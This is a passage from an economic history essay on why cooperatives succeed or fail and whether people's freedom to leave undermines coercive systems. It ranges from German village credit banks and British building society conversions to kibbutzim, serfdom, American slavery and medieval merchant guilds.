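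The British consumer movement was another competitor. The Co-operative Wholesale Society opened its own creameries in Ireland, according to History Ireland's *Irish co-operatives From creameries at the crossroads to multinationals*. Its members in Rochdale wanted cheap butter and the Irish farmers wanted a high price for it, and the fact that both sides were cooperatives gave neither a reason to give way.

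### Village banks in Germany

German farmers used cooperatives mainly to borrow. Commercial banks found small loans to peasants too risky and too much trouble, because they could not tell who would repay. In 1864 Friedrich Raiffeisen, a Rhineland mayor, founded a credit cooperative that took savings deposits and lent them to its members. According to *Diversification, Liquidity, and Supervision for Small Financial Institutions* (Guinnane 1995), Germany had about 19,000 credit cooperatives of various kinds by the First World War, and they accounted for about 8% of German banks' liabilities.

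Raiffeisen kept each cooperative small enough for members to know each other. In 1912, 71% of the cooperatives in his group were in places with 2,000 people or fewer. The loan committee knew whether a borrower drank, worked hard, or had debts elsewhere, and a borrower who defaulted still had to live among the people he had let down.

Unlimited liability gave members a reason to use what they knew about one another. Suppose a village bank with 100 members and no reserves lends 1,000 marks to a man who loses it. Each member owes 10 marks, and if some cannot pay, the richer ones owe more. A member who hears that the man is selling his cows therefore has a reason to tell the committee. *Thy neighbor's keeper* (Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane, 1994) modelled credit cooperatives as a way of giving members an incentive to monitor one another, and tested the model on German data. *Cooperatives as Information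 Machines* (2001), a study of several cooperatives' business records, found that they had efficiency advantages that explain at least part of their success.

A bank whose members all grow the same crop has a different problem, because after a bad harvest everyone wants to borrow and nobody can save. The rural cooperatives also made loans for ten years or more out of deposits that savers could withdraw at a few months' notice. They dealt with these problems by joining regional banks, which took deposits from cooperatives with money to spare and lent to those without. To use a regional bank, a cooperative usually had to belong to an auditing association, whose inspectors checked its books. No law required this at first, but a cooperative that refused lost the bank's services. German cooperatives thus built much of their own supervision through voluntary participation.

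Rivalry between groups in the movement strengthened that supervision. The liberal politician Hermann Schulze-Delitzsch ran a mainly urban group of credit cooperatives, and Wilhelm Haas led a rural one that grew much larger than Raiffeisen's because it left more decisions to the regions. The groups publicly accused each other of unsound banking. Guinnane argues that this forced each group to police its own members, since one failure would discredit every cooperative in the group.

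The cooperatives took business from village moneylenders, but this does not by itself show that a cooperative system beat an exploitative one, as many of the movement's supporters claimed. A moneylender's high interest rate does not prove exploitation, because a lender without a committee of neighbours to advise him loses more on bad loans and has to charge for it. Many of the moneylenders were Jewish, and some supporters valued the cooperatives partly because they took away Jews' livelihoods. Raiffeisen excluded Jews from his organisation, and his newspaper printed antisemitic articles. Women were also rarely able to join, and those who inherited membership from a husband could not attend meetings.

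The German states were at first hostile to cooperatives. In 1859 Saxony stopped Schulze-Delitzsch's cooperatives from meeting in Dresden. In 1867 Prussia passed a law that let cooperatives sue, borrow and own property in their own names, and a national law of 1889 required outside audits. In 1895 Prussia opened a state bank to lend to cooperatives' regional banks. Rural credit cooperatives multiplied fastest after 1890, so cheap state credit may have helped, but they had spread to many regions without it.

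### Village banks in Ireland and the Netherlands

Plunkett's society brought Raiffeisen's model to Ireland in the 1890s, starting with a bank at Doneraile in County Cork. According to The Irish Times' *An Irishman's Diary*, the writer George Russell promoted the banks, and for some years his salary was paid by the Congested Districts Board, a state body for the poor west of the country. By the early 1920s hardly any of the banks remained.

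History Ireland's *Irish Credit Unions* describes how the Irish banks attracted too few deposits to cover their loans, depended on state support, and kept poor control of their money. These faults may have had a common cause. The Irish banks often lent government money, so their members may have had less reason to stop a neighbour from wasting a loan than German members, whose banks lent the village's own savings. In a 1994 article, Guinnane concluded that members of the Irish banks were unwilling to enforce the rules on each other.

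Colvin and McLaughlin (2013), in *Raiffeisenism abroad*, compare Ireland with the Netherlands, where the model arrived at about the same time and lasted. They attribute the difference to competition. Dutch village banks entered parts of the market that few others served, while Irish farmers already had long-established banks and other lenders to choose from. On this account, the Irish incumbents did not have to act to keep the cooperatives out, because they already met enough of the demand that a new bank with volunteer staff had little to offer. If that is right, the cooperatives failed more because Irish farmers had little need for them than because the farmers could not cooperate.

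### Tobacco pools

American tobacco growers had reason to want an alternative. Thousands of small farmers sold to a handful of manufacturers, and in 1920 the price of burley, the main Kentucky variety, fell by more than half. Aaron Sapiro, a Californian lawyer, travelled the country promoting a plan for farmers to control the sale of a whole crop. Growers would contract to deliver everything they produced to an association for several years. The association would store the crop, sell it gradually instead of all at once after the harvest, and pay members the average price for each grade.

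Sapiro wanted these to be assurance contracts, taking effect only if enough growers signed. The burley growers set the threshold at three quarters of the crop and passed it in late 1921. Growers in Virginia and the Carolinas formed a similar association, as did dark tobacco growers in Kentucky and Tennessee. Burley prices recovered from about 13 cents a pound the year before to more than 20, though the 1921 crop was also much smaller.

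Membership was voluntary, more so than in earlier attempts. Between about 1905 and 1909, masked bands called the Night Riders had burned warehouses in western Kentucky and whipped farmers who would not join an association opposing the tobacco trust. Sapiro's associations recruited members through persuasion, newspapers and banks, and sued to hold them to their contracts.

American farmers got more legal help from the state than Danish farmers ever had. Antitrust law had long threatened American farm cooperatives, and some states had prosecuted dairy farmers for fixing prices. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 gave farmers a federal right to market their crops together. The same year, Kentucky passed a law that made cooperatives' contracts with their members enforceable and fined warehouses that knowingly sold a member's tobacco outside the cooperative.

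The pools still failed. Like other agreements whose benefits reach outsiders, they raised the price for growers who had not signed. If tobacco sold for 20 cents a pound, an outsider with 5,000 pounds would get $1,000 at auction, while a member with the same crop would get perhaps $400 on delivery and the rest over the next year or two, less the association's costs. Manufacturers could also buy from outsiders first and leave the association with unsold stocks. Higher prices encouraged everyone to plant more, and the associations had no power to stop them.

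Members began to sell at auction under the names of relatives or tenants. The associations took many to court and usually won, but they lost a great deal of goodwill by suing over a few hundred dollars of tobacco. The association in Virginia and the Carolinas went into receivership in 1926. The burley association failed to persuade enough growers to sign a second contract and took in no more crops. The US Supreme Court upheld the Kentucky law in 1928, two years too late to help either association.

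The federal government later did what the pools could not. Under a 1934 law, growers who did not agree to limit their output had to pay a tax of at least a quarter of the sale price of their tobacco. Olson thought large groups needed this kind of coercion. Orange growers in California managed without coercion for longer. Their exchange packed and shipped members' fruit and sold it under the Sunkist brand, which outsiders could not use. This gave growers a reason to belong even when outsiders also got good prices.

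### Conditions that recur

Cooperatives did best when their members were alike. The Danish landowner withdrew his 40 cows because the creamery was about to give every member one vote, however many cows they had. In eastern Germany, where a few people owned much of the land, Haas accepted limited liability because rich landowners would not join a bank that could make them pay everyone's debts. The tobacco associations had large planters and poor tenants under the same contract, and the tenants could least afford to wait for their money.

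Members also need to see that each gets what they are owed. A grocery bill is easy to add up, and fat in milk became easy to measure. Tobacco was harder to assess because graders judged the leaf by eye, and a grower who disagreed with his grade could suspect the association of cheating him.

Cooperatives may not need a monopoly to escape from in order to spread. German peasants and indebted shoppers had few alternatives, but so did tobacco growers, whose pools collapsed. Danish creamery cooperatives spread when there was no large private creamery business to displace. Cooperatives may instead have spread fastest where no strong rival had yet taken the trade. In Ireland, where farmers had private creameries and established banks, both creamery and credit cooperatives struggled. That fits the view that incumbents keep cooperatives small, though in these cases they did so mainly by offering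 a tolerable service.

Enforceable promises matter most when members borrow to build something that is worthless unless they keep using it. A creamery with a ten-year loan needed its members to stay, whereas a shop with £28 of stock could let them come and go. But the tobacco contracts were as enforceable as the Danish ones, and members still broke them. A creamery with fifty members could see whose milk was missing from the cart, and a member who left had no other buyer nearby for milk that would soon go sour. A tobacco association had tens of thousands of members, and any of them could store the crop in a barn, wait for a good price, and drive it to auction.

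## What happens to cooperatives after they succeed

A cooperative can attract members and still disappear, because the members may vote to divide what it owns. Most of Britain's large building societies, which were mutual lenders owned by their savers and borrowers with one vote each, disappeared this way. Between 1989 and 2000, ten of the 15 largest became banks or sold themselves to one, taking about 80% of the industry's assets with them, according to *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies* by Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell.

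### Voting for a windfall

Members of the earliest building societies paid in regularly, built houses together, drew lots for them, and wound up the society once everyone had a home. From 1845, permanent societies also took savings from people who did not want a house. These societies had no natural end, so their profits accumulated, reaching a reported £16 billion by the mid-1990s. For most of that time, the law made it very hard for members to get at the money. Cook, Deakin and Hughes (2001) argue in *Mutuality and Corporate Governance* that this restriction prevented conflict between savers and borrowers and stopped any one generation from taking what earlier ones had left.

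The Building Societies Act 1986 allowed a society to become a company with shareholders if its members approved. Suppose a society has a million members and £1 billion to share out, so each member gets £1,000. A saver with £2,000 who earns half a percentage point more interest from a mutual lender than from a bank loses £10 a year if the society converts, so the £1,000 covers her losses for 100 years. A borrower who owes £50,000 and would pay half a point more loses £250 a year, so he is worse off after four years. Savers outnumber borrowers, and future members have no vote.

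Abbey National converted first, in 1989. It gave five million members 100 free shares each, worth £130 at the issue price, and The Independent calculated that the same shares were worth £1,221 ten years later. Most of the other large societies followed in 1997. Members received £20 billion that year, according to the French journal Revue Banque, and lenders with half of the mortgage market converted within twelve months. The £20 billion exceeded the societies' reserves, presumably because share prices also reflected expected profits. The life insurer Norwich Union converted in the same months (Lyons, 1997, *Converted societies look to expand*).

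The prospect of a windfall also meant that every new member reduced the existing members' share of the reserves, whereas another saver had cost them nothing when nobody could touch the money. If 250,000 people opened accounts with £100 each to qualify for the payment in the example, everyone would get £800 instead of £1,000. The press called such people carpetbaggers, and several societies raised their minimum deposits to keep them out.

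Supporters of the mutual form, including Co-op News in *The big bang*, objected that the money came partly from people who had died. The article adds that the votes ignored the rights of future members. Cook and colleagues conclude that the main winners were the speculators and the managers, whose pay and status rose, while borrowers paid more for their loans. They also describe the opposite view, that conversion replaced an outdated kind of business with a more efficient one.

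None of the ten converted societies is still an independent company. Banks, including other converted societies, bought four outright. The other six floated on the stock market. The table shows what became of them, using dates from Shiwakoti and colleagues and the Building Societies Association's *List of demutualised building societies*.

| Society | Became a bank | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
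| Abbey National | 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Alliance & Leicester | April 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Halifax | June 1997 | Merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001; Lloyds took over the merged bank in January 2009 |
| Woolwich | July 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Northern Rock | October 1997 | The government nationalised it in February 2008 |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | In September 2008 the government took its mortgages, and Santander its savings accounts and branches |

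Shiwakoti and colleagues compared the converted lenders with ten remaining building societies and seven banks from 1987 to 2007. After converting, the lenders took more risk in both funding and lending, and their capital weakened. A building society must raise at least half its funds from its members and can keep all its profit as reserves. The converted lenders could borrow freely from other financial institutions and had to pay dividends.

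The record of converted building societies is only moderate evidence that mutual lenders are safer. Banks that had never been mutual also needed rescuing in 2008, and the Dunfermline Building Society, a mutual, failed in 2009 after lending heavily on commercial property. A takeover like the Woolwich's is also not a failure. But the record weakens the claim that conversion produced stronger businesses.

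Since 1997 the remaining societies have protected themselves by requiring new members to sign over any future windfall to a charitable foundation, so newcomers would gain nothing from a conversion. Existing members kept their right to a windfall, and in 1998 members of Nationwide, the largest remaining society, only narrowly voted down a proposal to convert. The protection grows as membership turns over. If one member in twenty leaves each year and is replaced, only about a third of the members still stand to gain after twenty years. No society has converted since 2000, though Shiwakoti and colleagues note that most of those left are too small to float on their own.

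### Who leaves when everyone gets the same

Members of Israel's kibbutzim could not cash out a share of the property, because it belonged to the community. The first of these communal settlements dates from 1910, and by 1995 there were 268 with 120,000 members. Members pooled everything they earned and divided it equally, so there was a risk that the people who could earn most elsewhere would leave.

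*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007) treats the kibbutz as a form of insurance. Young people join and promise to share before they know whether they will be high or low earners. High earners later have a reason to break the promise by leaving, but they would lose the income they receive from the kibbutz's common property. Suppose half the members can earn $40,000 a year and the other half $20,000. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, the most equal division that keeps the high earners from leaving.

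| Income per member from common property | High earner gets | Low earner gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 28 |
| 8 | 40 | 36 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 16 | 46 | 46 |

A kibbutz can share equally once its property yields $10,000 a person, which is half the gap between high and low earnings. If the property yields less, the kibbutz has to pay its high earners more than the others or lose them.

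Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that on leaving a kibbutz, "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". People born on a kibbutz couldn't take a house either, and their parents had no savings to give them. For many years kibbutzim also discouraged their young people from taking the exam that Israeli universities required, which kept members in by worsening their prospects elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a cooperative keeps its members by treating them well.

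A financial crisis in the 1980s tested the theory. Kibbutzim had borrowed heavily while high inflation was reducing the real value of their debts. In 1985 the government stopped the inflation, interest rates rose sharply, and many kibbutzim could not repay. How badly each was hurt depended largely on when it had taken out its loans. Kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts, but a settlement with the banks and the government ended this, so some were suddenly much poorer than others.

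More than a fifth of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995. Abramitzky found that having at least a high school education raised the chance of leaving by about 10 percentage points, and having a highly skilled job raised it by about 8. Members who moved to the city earned more there than similar people who had always lived in the city. People who moved from the city to a kibbutz had earned less than those who stayed, even though kibbutzim screened applicants. A reviewer of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* warns against generalising from these twelve years to the whole history of the movement.

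Most kibbutzim eventually gave up equal sharing. By 2004 only about 15% still practised it, and the majority had a "safety net" system in which members kept part of what they earned. In Abramitzky's sample of 184 kibbutzim, a kibbutz of average wealth had about a 14% chance of still sharing equally, and one a standard deviation richer had a 26% chance. Belonging to the more socialist of the two main movements raised the chance from 14% to 23%. Wealth alone explained about 14% of the variation in equality and ideology about 6%, so most of it had other causes.

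Burdin (2013), in *Essays on Worker-Managed Firms*, also found that better-paid members were more likely to leave Uruguay's worker cooperatives, using pay records from 1997 to 2010. In 1997, low-paid workers earned about 18% more in cooperatives than similar workers in conventional firms, while highly paid workers earned about 3% less. Members paid above their cooperative's median were 3.7 times as likely to quit in a given month as those paid below it. They were about five times as likely in cooperatives with unusually equal pay, and about two and a half times as likely in those with unusually unequal pay. The gap was also smaller among founders, who probably believed more strongly in the project but may also have had more invested in it.

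Well-paid people may also quit conventional firms more often, but Burdin had no comparable records for those firms. The difference in how often high earners quit equal and unequal cooperatives is therefore better evidence that equality drives them away. Equality also has benefits. In Burdin's survey of 193 cooperatives, those with more equal pay needed fewer supervisors and relied more on members monitoring one another.

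### Selling the mill

Members of the plywood cooperatives of the US Pacific Northwest owned shares that they could sell. Workers founded the first of about thirty, Olympia Veneer, in Washington state in 1921. According to APA's *Plywood in Retrospect*, a trade association history, shares first cost $500 and then $1,000, which members could pay partly by working in the mill. Only 90 to 100 of the shareholders worked there at the start, because most of the others did not want to leave fairly good jobs for an uncertain venture.

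Craig and Pencavel's *Participation and Productivity* (1995) found that the cooperative mills were at least as productive as conventional ones. Their earlier study, *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (1992), used share prices to show that membership had been extremely profitable, which means that the shares sold for less than they were worth.

Success made the shares hard for workers to afford. If a member earns $6,000 a year more than a hired worker and the interest rate is 10%, a share is worth about $60,000. A young worker with no savings may be able to raise only $20,000. A retiring member can accept that, or hope that a timber company will buy the whole mill at full value. The low share prices that Craig and Pencavel found fit this account, although buyers may also have paid less because the mill might close.

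Olympia Veneer sold out to the United States Plywood Corporation in the 1950s, when most of its workers were not shareholders. Most of the other cooperatives had closed or sold by the 1990s. Conventional mills in the region were also closing as large logs became scarce, so the decline is not good evidence against worker ownership. But the members who sold kept the value of their cooperative, and no new cooperative took its place.

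Israel's worker cooperatives, which were separate from the kibbutzim, changed mostly by hiring non-members, who Olsen reports usually made up more than half of their workforce after 1980. In 2022 the members of Egged, the country's largest bus cooperative, agreed to sell a controlling stake to an investment fund. Uruguay legally limits worker cooperatives to one hired worker for every five members, but members were only 40 to 45% of the people working in firms that had registered as producer cooperatives. Ben-Ner's argument that members gain by hiring non-members seems to hold even where a rule discourages it.

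### Locking up the capital

An asset lock removes the temptation to sell. Italian cooperatives must put part of their profits into indivisible reserves, which members can never share out. If a cooperative dissolves or becomes an ordinary company, its reserves go to a fund that supports other cooperatives. Members therefore cannot gain a windfall by voting to convert, as building society members did.

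The drawback, as in Mill's Paris associations, is that members close to retirement have less reason to invest. Italy has offset this by taxing the reserves lightly. Suppose a member's share of the profit is €1,000, or €750 after tax if she takes it home. If the cooperative invests the untaxed €1,000 at a return of 10%, she gets €100 a year and recovers the €750 in seven and a half years. If the profit were taxed first, the cooperative could invest only €750, she would get €75 a year, and recovering the €750 would take ten years. A member eight years from retirement would vote for the investment only if the reserves were exempt.

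The French cooperatives that invested at least as fast as conventional firms also have indivisible reserves, so these reserves do not seem to prevent cooperatives from keeping up on investment. Members of a firm that is losing its market may still suffer, because they cannot easily sell the firm to someone who could use its assets better.

The legislature that wrote an asset lock can also undo it. British law kept the building societies' reserves out of reach for well over a century, until a single act of Parliament released them. The charitable assignments may be harder for a legislature to undo, since each member has signed one personally.

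An asset lock also doesn't stop members from hiring non-members. SACMI, which nine mechanics and blacksmiths founded in the Italian town of Imola in 1919, is still a cooperative and a leading maker of machinery for ceramic tiles, but its members are a small minority of its employees worldwide.

### What leavers may take with them

Free exit, which the optimists count on to discipline institutions, can also dissolve a good cooperative if members can take their share of the capital with them. Suppose 100 members own $10 million of machines and buildings, or $100,000 each. If ten leave with their shares, the cooperative has to find $1 million, perhaps by selling machines. The others may then hurry to leave while there is still money to pay them, as depositors do in a bank run.

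If leavers get nothing, the capital is safe, but the threat of leaving is much weaker. A member who gets $8,000 a year from the common property will stay even if she could earn $7,000 more elsewhere. If she could earn no more elsewhere, managers could waste most of the $8,000, or favour their friends with it, before she had reason to go. Maria's employer had the same kind of power in the CORE Econ example, and a cooperative that used it to keep some members badly off would be exploiting them.

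Most lasting cooperatives let departing members take some of the capital but not all of it. At Mondragon, whose first factory opened in 1956, members who retire or leave can take the money in their individual capital accounts but no part of the common reserve. The cooperative may also hold back some of the account from people who leave early and spread the payment over several years. Members can therefore leave a bad cooperative without draining its capital so quickly that it collapses.

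Mondragon's cooperatives have also raised their limit on the ratio of highest to lowest pay, from about 3 to 1 in the early years to about 6 to 1 in most cases, partly to keep managers. Burdin cites an estimate that worker cooperatives, including Mondragon's, produce 8% of the Basque Country's industrial output and 4% of its total output. In the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, they account for 13% of economic activity. On this evidence, cooperatives can last for generations and become a substantial part of a regional economy.

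Much of Mondragon's growth came through hired workers and subsidiaries, many of them abroad, where few employees are members. When Fagor Electrodomésticos, its household appliance maker, went bankrupt in 2013, the group found other jobs or early retirement for most of the Basque members, but workers at the Polish subsidiary were not entitled to the same help. By the definition used here, Mondragon is a cooperative system for its members but closer to an ordinary employer for many of its other workers.

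Mondragon has lost some of its strongest member cooperatives, much as the kibbutzim lost their best-educated members. Its cooperatives pool part of their profits to help those in difficulty, which costs the successful ones most. In December 2022 the members of Orona, which makes lifts, and Ulma, an industrial group, voted by large majorities to leave. The two were among Mondragon's largest contributors and wanted more independence, and both remained cooperatives after leaving.

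## Whether the freedom to leave ends coercive systems

A firm with bad terms may lose its workers to a better one, but slavery and serfdom hold people by force, so they can last even if nobody would choose them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) point out in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* that most work was coerced through much of history. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were still in forced labour in 2021.

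### Free land, free peasants and idle landowners

The economist Evsey Domar thought that landowners needed force where land was plentiful and workers were scarce. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), he argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together, although any two of them can.

Suppose any family can clear a farm and grow 100 bushels a year. To hire a family, a landowner must offer about 100 bushels, which is all it would grow for him, so he earns nothing. The country fills with family farms, as the American North did. If the government gives all the land to a few owners, the peasants have to work for them, but the owners still compete for workers. An owner who pays 60 bushels keeps 40 per family, so a neighbour offers 70, and the bidding continues until the wage is close to 100. The owners can live off the peasants only if the government also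 forbids the peasants to move. Freedom to move can therefore protect people who own nothing, as long as workers are scarce and owners bid against each other.

Domar's main example was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow was often at war and paid its soldiers in land, which was worth little without peasants to work it. From 1552 the conquest of the Volga region opened up better soil, and peasants left the centre of the country in large numbers. The richest landowners also lured peasants away from the soldiers' estates by offering them privileges and protection.

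The landowners were in effect playing a public goods game. As a group, they would have gained if nobody had taken in another owner's peasants, but each gained by doing so. Free riding can undermine an exploitative system as well as a cooperative one. The Russian state solved the problem by restricting and then banning peasants' movement, and a law code of 1649 let owners reclaim runaways however long ago they had left. Some villagers also wanted to keep their neighbours from leaving, because each village owed its taxes jointly and those who stayed had to pay the leavers' share, like the Danish farmers whose neighbours left a creamery in debt.

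Domar acknowledged that free land does not produce serfdom by itself, because the outcome depends on what the government does, which his theory doesn't explain. He also considered when an owner would free his workers voluntarily. The table gives an example, with figures per worker per year.

| | Free worker produces | Wage | Owner keeps | Slave produces | Cost of keeping a slave | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
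| At first | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| After economic growth | 150 | 100 | 50 | 110 | 30 | 80 |
| In a crowded, poor country | 70 | 32 | 38 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

In the first row, free workers produce more, but the owner still prefers slaves because free workers keep most of what they produce. Growth can strengthen this preference by raising wages. The owner gains from freeing his workers only in the last row, where there are so many people that a free worker earns barely enough to live on. In this example, slavery ends when the outside option is terrible, which is the opposite of what the optimists expect.

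### Why a better outside option weakens coercion

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer spends money on force, such as guards, weapons or the favour of local judges. A worker who refuses the job gets her next-best alternative, minus the harm the employer can do to her as she leaves. Force therefore lets the employer hire her on terms she would otherwise reject.

The employer pays the worker when the work succeeds and may punish her when it fails. Her effort makes success more likely. Each extra dollar of harm he can threaten lets him cut the payment for success by a dollar. If she succeeds nine times in ten, this saves him 90 cents on average, but if she succeeds five times in ten, it saves him only 50 cents. Employers who want harder work therefore use more force.

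A free worker usually does better with a more productive employer, but a coerced worker does worse, because such an employer wants more effort and uses more force to get it. In the model, force raises output per worker but always lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer, so a slave plantation can be highly productive despite this loss.

In the model, an employer hires fewer guards when his workers have better jobs available elsewhere. A worker with a good alternative costs more to motivate, so he settles for less effort, and force is then worth less to him. Suppose a worker's outside option is worth 10 and her employer can do harm worth 6, which leaves her with 4. If the outside option rises to 14 and the employer cuts the harm to 5, she has 9. She gains 5 from an improvement of 4, even though she stays in the same job.

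A worker's outside option also depends on where she would end up after leaving. Suppose a free job is worth 20 and every coercive employer can do harm worth 6 to someone who leaves. If half of all runaways end up with another coercive employer, the outside option is worth 14. If three quarters do, it is worth only 2. A worker surrounded by coercive employers may therefore gain almost nothing from running away, even if the free jobs are good.

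### After the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed a third or more of its people within a few years. By Domar's reasoning, the resulting shortage of workers should have strengthened serfdom. Serfdom instead declined in western Europe, where Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little help. But in much of eastern Europe, lords tightened serfdom over the following centuries, in what historians call the second serfdom.

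In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a shortage of workers makes coercion more profitable by raising the price of what workers produce, and less profitable by raising what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose the shortage adds 10 to the value of what a serf can produce for the lord. The lord uses less force if it also adds 15 to what she could earn in a town, and more if it adds only 3.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe was closer to the first case, and that the second was more likely in the east because towns there were few and weak and western buyers wanted eastern grain. They offer this as a plausible reading and do not test it against wages and prices. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested the relationship within one region, using records of more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in 1757. Lords there generally demanded more forced labour where land was more plentiful relative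 to people, as Domar would expect.

Politics probably mattered too. Domar suggested that the plague divided English landowners, since those who had lost most of their peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. From 1351, Parliament tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level, without lasting success. English landowners thus had the same free-rider problem as Russian landowners, but their government was less able to solve it.

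### American slavery

In 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States, and their owners were still making money. Alfred Conrad and John Meyer estimated in 1958 that planters on most land earned 4.5 to 8% a year on what they paid for a field hand, about as much as other investments yielded. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman put the figure at about 10% in *Time on the Cross* (1974). The price of a young male field hand in New Orleans rose from about $1,100 to $1,800 during the 1850s, which suggests that buyers did not expect slavery to end soon.

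Domar showed why we can conclude little from planters' frequent complaints that slaves cost too much to be profitable. If people bid up the price of slaves until it reflects everything an owner can expect to extract from them, a new buyer earns only the ordinary return. The larger profit goes to whoever already owned slaves when the price rose.

Fogel and Engerman also made the more controversial claim that southern slave farms produced about 40% more than northern farms from the same land, labour and equipment. Paul David and Peter Temin objected that this calculation measured the value of crops, so part of the difference reflected the strong demand for cotton. Gavin Wright added that the 1860 census had recorded an exceptionally large cotton harvest. Herbert Gutman challenged the book's picture of how owners treated slaves. Fogel and Engerman had calculated 0.7 whippings per field hand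 per year from one Louisiana planter's diary. Gutman pointed out that the same figures meant somebody on the plantation was whipped every four or five days.

These critics mostly disputed the efficiency of slave farms and the treatment of slaves, not the owners' profits. What happened after emancipation suggests that much of the extra output had come from long hours and gang labour that workers couldn't refuse. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that the hours worked per head by the rural black population fell by 28 to 37%, as women and children in particular spent less time in the fields. Planters tried to keep people working in gangs for wages, but freed people refused, and most ended up farming separate plots as tenants.

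If free workers had produced more than slaves, slaves could in principle have bought their freedom. In the first row of the table, a freed worker who produced 100 could pay her former owner 55 a year and keep 45, leaving both better off. But southern law did not recognise contracts made by slaves, and courts protected the owner's claim instead of enforcing such bargains. Owners could also take slaves' savings, and many states made it hard to free anyone.

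Few slaves could escape. The 1850 census counted 1,011 people who had escaped in the previous year and not been recaptured, and the 1860 census counted 803, or about one in 5,000 slaves. Owners may have underreported escapes, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to threaten slavery. A federal law of 1850 required northern officials to help return runaways, as Russian law required officials to do with runaway peasants.

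Free people could avoid the South, and about seven in eight immigrants settled in the free states. This did not bankrupt the planters, who did not need immigrants, but it helped give the North more voters. In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any slave state, and eleven of them tried to leave the Union. The North also had a much larger population from which to raise an army. Foot voting therefore helped end American slavery through elections and war rather than competition for workers.

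The war also made escape far easier. About half a million slaves reached the Union army's lines before the fighting ended, and a constitutional amendment abolished slavery in December 1865. Elsewhere too, force or law usually ended slavery. Slaves in Haiti freed themselves by revolt. The British Parliament ended slavery in most of the empire from 1834 and paid owners £20 million. Brazil comes closest to the optimists' account. In 1887 slaves left the coffee plantations of São Paulo in large numbers, army officers asked to be excused from hunting them down, and planters turned to European immigrants. Brazil's parliament abolished slavery the next year, when much of it had already collapsed.

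### Merchants who could stay away

Foreign merchants could choose not to visit a medieval ruler's port, but once they arrived, the ruler could seize their goods even after promising them safety. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds made such promises credible by threatening to boycott the port.

A single merchant's threat to stay away is too weak to stop a ruler from seizing his cargo. Suppose 100 merchants visit a port and each pays 10 a year in tax. At an interest rate of 10%, one merchant's future taxes are worth 100 to the ruler, so the ruler gains by seizing a cargo worth 150. If all 100 merchants stayed away in response, the ruler would lose taxes worth 10,000.

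But once most merchants have left, the port is very short of goods, and the first merchant to return might pay 50 a year in taxes. Those future taxes are worth 500 to the ruler, who therefore has good reason to treat him well. That gives the merchant good reason to return, so the boycott holds only if the merchants also punish those who break it.

The German merchants in Bruges were better able to use the threat of leaving once their home towns could enforce a boycott. In 1280 they moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg together with most of the other foreign merchants, and Bruges offered new terms two years later. According to Greif's *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, the city then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans, whose local association had no power over merchants back home. In 1284 the German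 towns boycotted Norway, and when Bremen refused to take part, they shut its merchants out of all their trading stations abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges without the other foreign merchants and won.

The towns went further in 1358, when they threatened to permanently exclude any member that broke a new boycott of Bruges. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges, but Cologne turned them down, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

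Security seems to have mattered more to merchants than low taxes. A 1161 treaty protected Genoese merchants in North Africa and cut the 10% customs duty only slightly. Their trade, which had never exceeded 500 lire a year, rose to more than 1,000.

Dessí and Ogilvie (2003), in *Social Capital and Collusion*, reject this account of the guilds. Most guilds were associations of local traders who never went abroad, and all of them had privileges at home, typically a monopoly of local trade that they paid the ruler for. Boycotts were also incomplete. When Pisa's merchants stopped trading with Sicily in 1137, those of Genoa and Venice carried on, and smugglers weakened the boycott of 1358. Guilds also attacked one another over privileges, so they caused some of the danger they were supposed to prevent. On this view, rulers supported guilds because they were a convenient way to tax trade, and their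 members gained at everyone else's expense.

Greif accepts that guilds had monopolies at home and thinks these helped make boycotts work. A Flemish merchant who broke a boycott could lose his right to trade alongside the others, and that right was valuable only because outsiders lacked it. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that guilds needed to limit their membership but not to punish members. Both accounts imply that guilds got their power over rulers partly by keeping people out. By the definition used here, many guilds were cooperative for their members but exploitative toward the traders and customers they shut out.

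In *Cities of Commerce* (2013), Gelderblom gives more credit to competition between cities. Bruges, Antwerp and Amsterdam led the trade of the Low Countries in turn between 1250 and 1650. Each city's magistrates feared losing merchants to a rival, so they kept adapting courts, markets and financial services to what merchants wanted, and opened them to traders from anywhere. This worked because there were many cities, merchants could easily move, and the cities were largely free to set their own rules. When Spanish troops took Antwerp in 1585, many of its merchants left, and Amsterdam gained from those who moved there.

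This resembles Tiebout's model of towns competing for residents, but the competition protected only people whom the cities wanted and who could leave. Amsterdam's largest trade was in Baltic grain, much of which serfs grew on Polish estates. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, western demand for that grain gave lords a reason to use more force. Dutch ships also carried roughly half a million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Rulers and merchants can treat one group well because its members might leave, while profiting from another group that cannot leave.

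### How the first states began

States have stopped people from leaving more often than any other institution. People may have founded the first states to cooperate, or a powerful group may have created them to take what others produced. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) tested these two possibilities in southern Iraq, where some of the world's earliest states formed.

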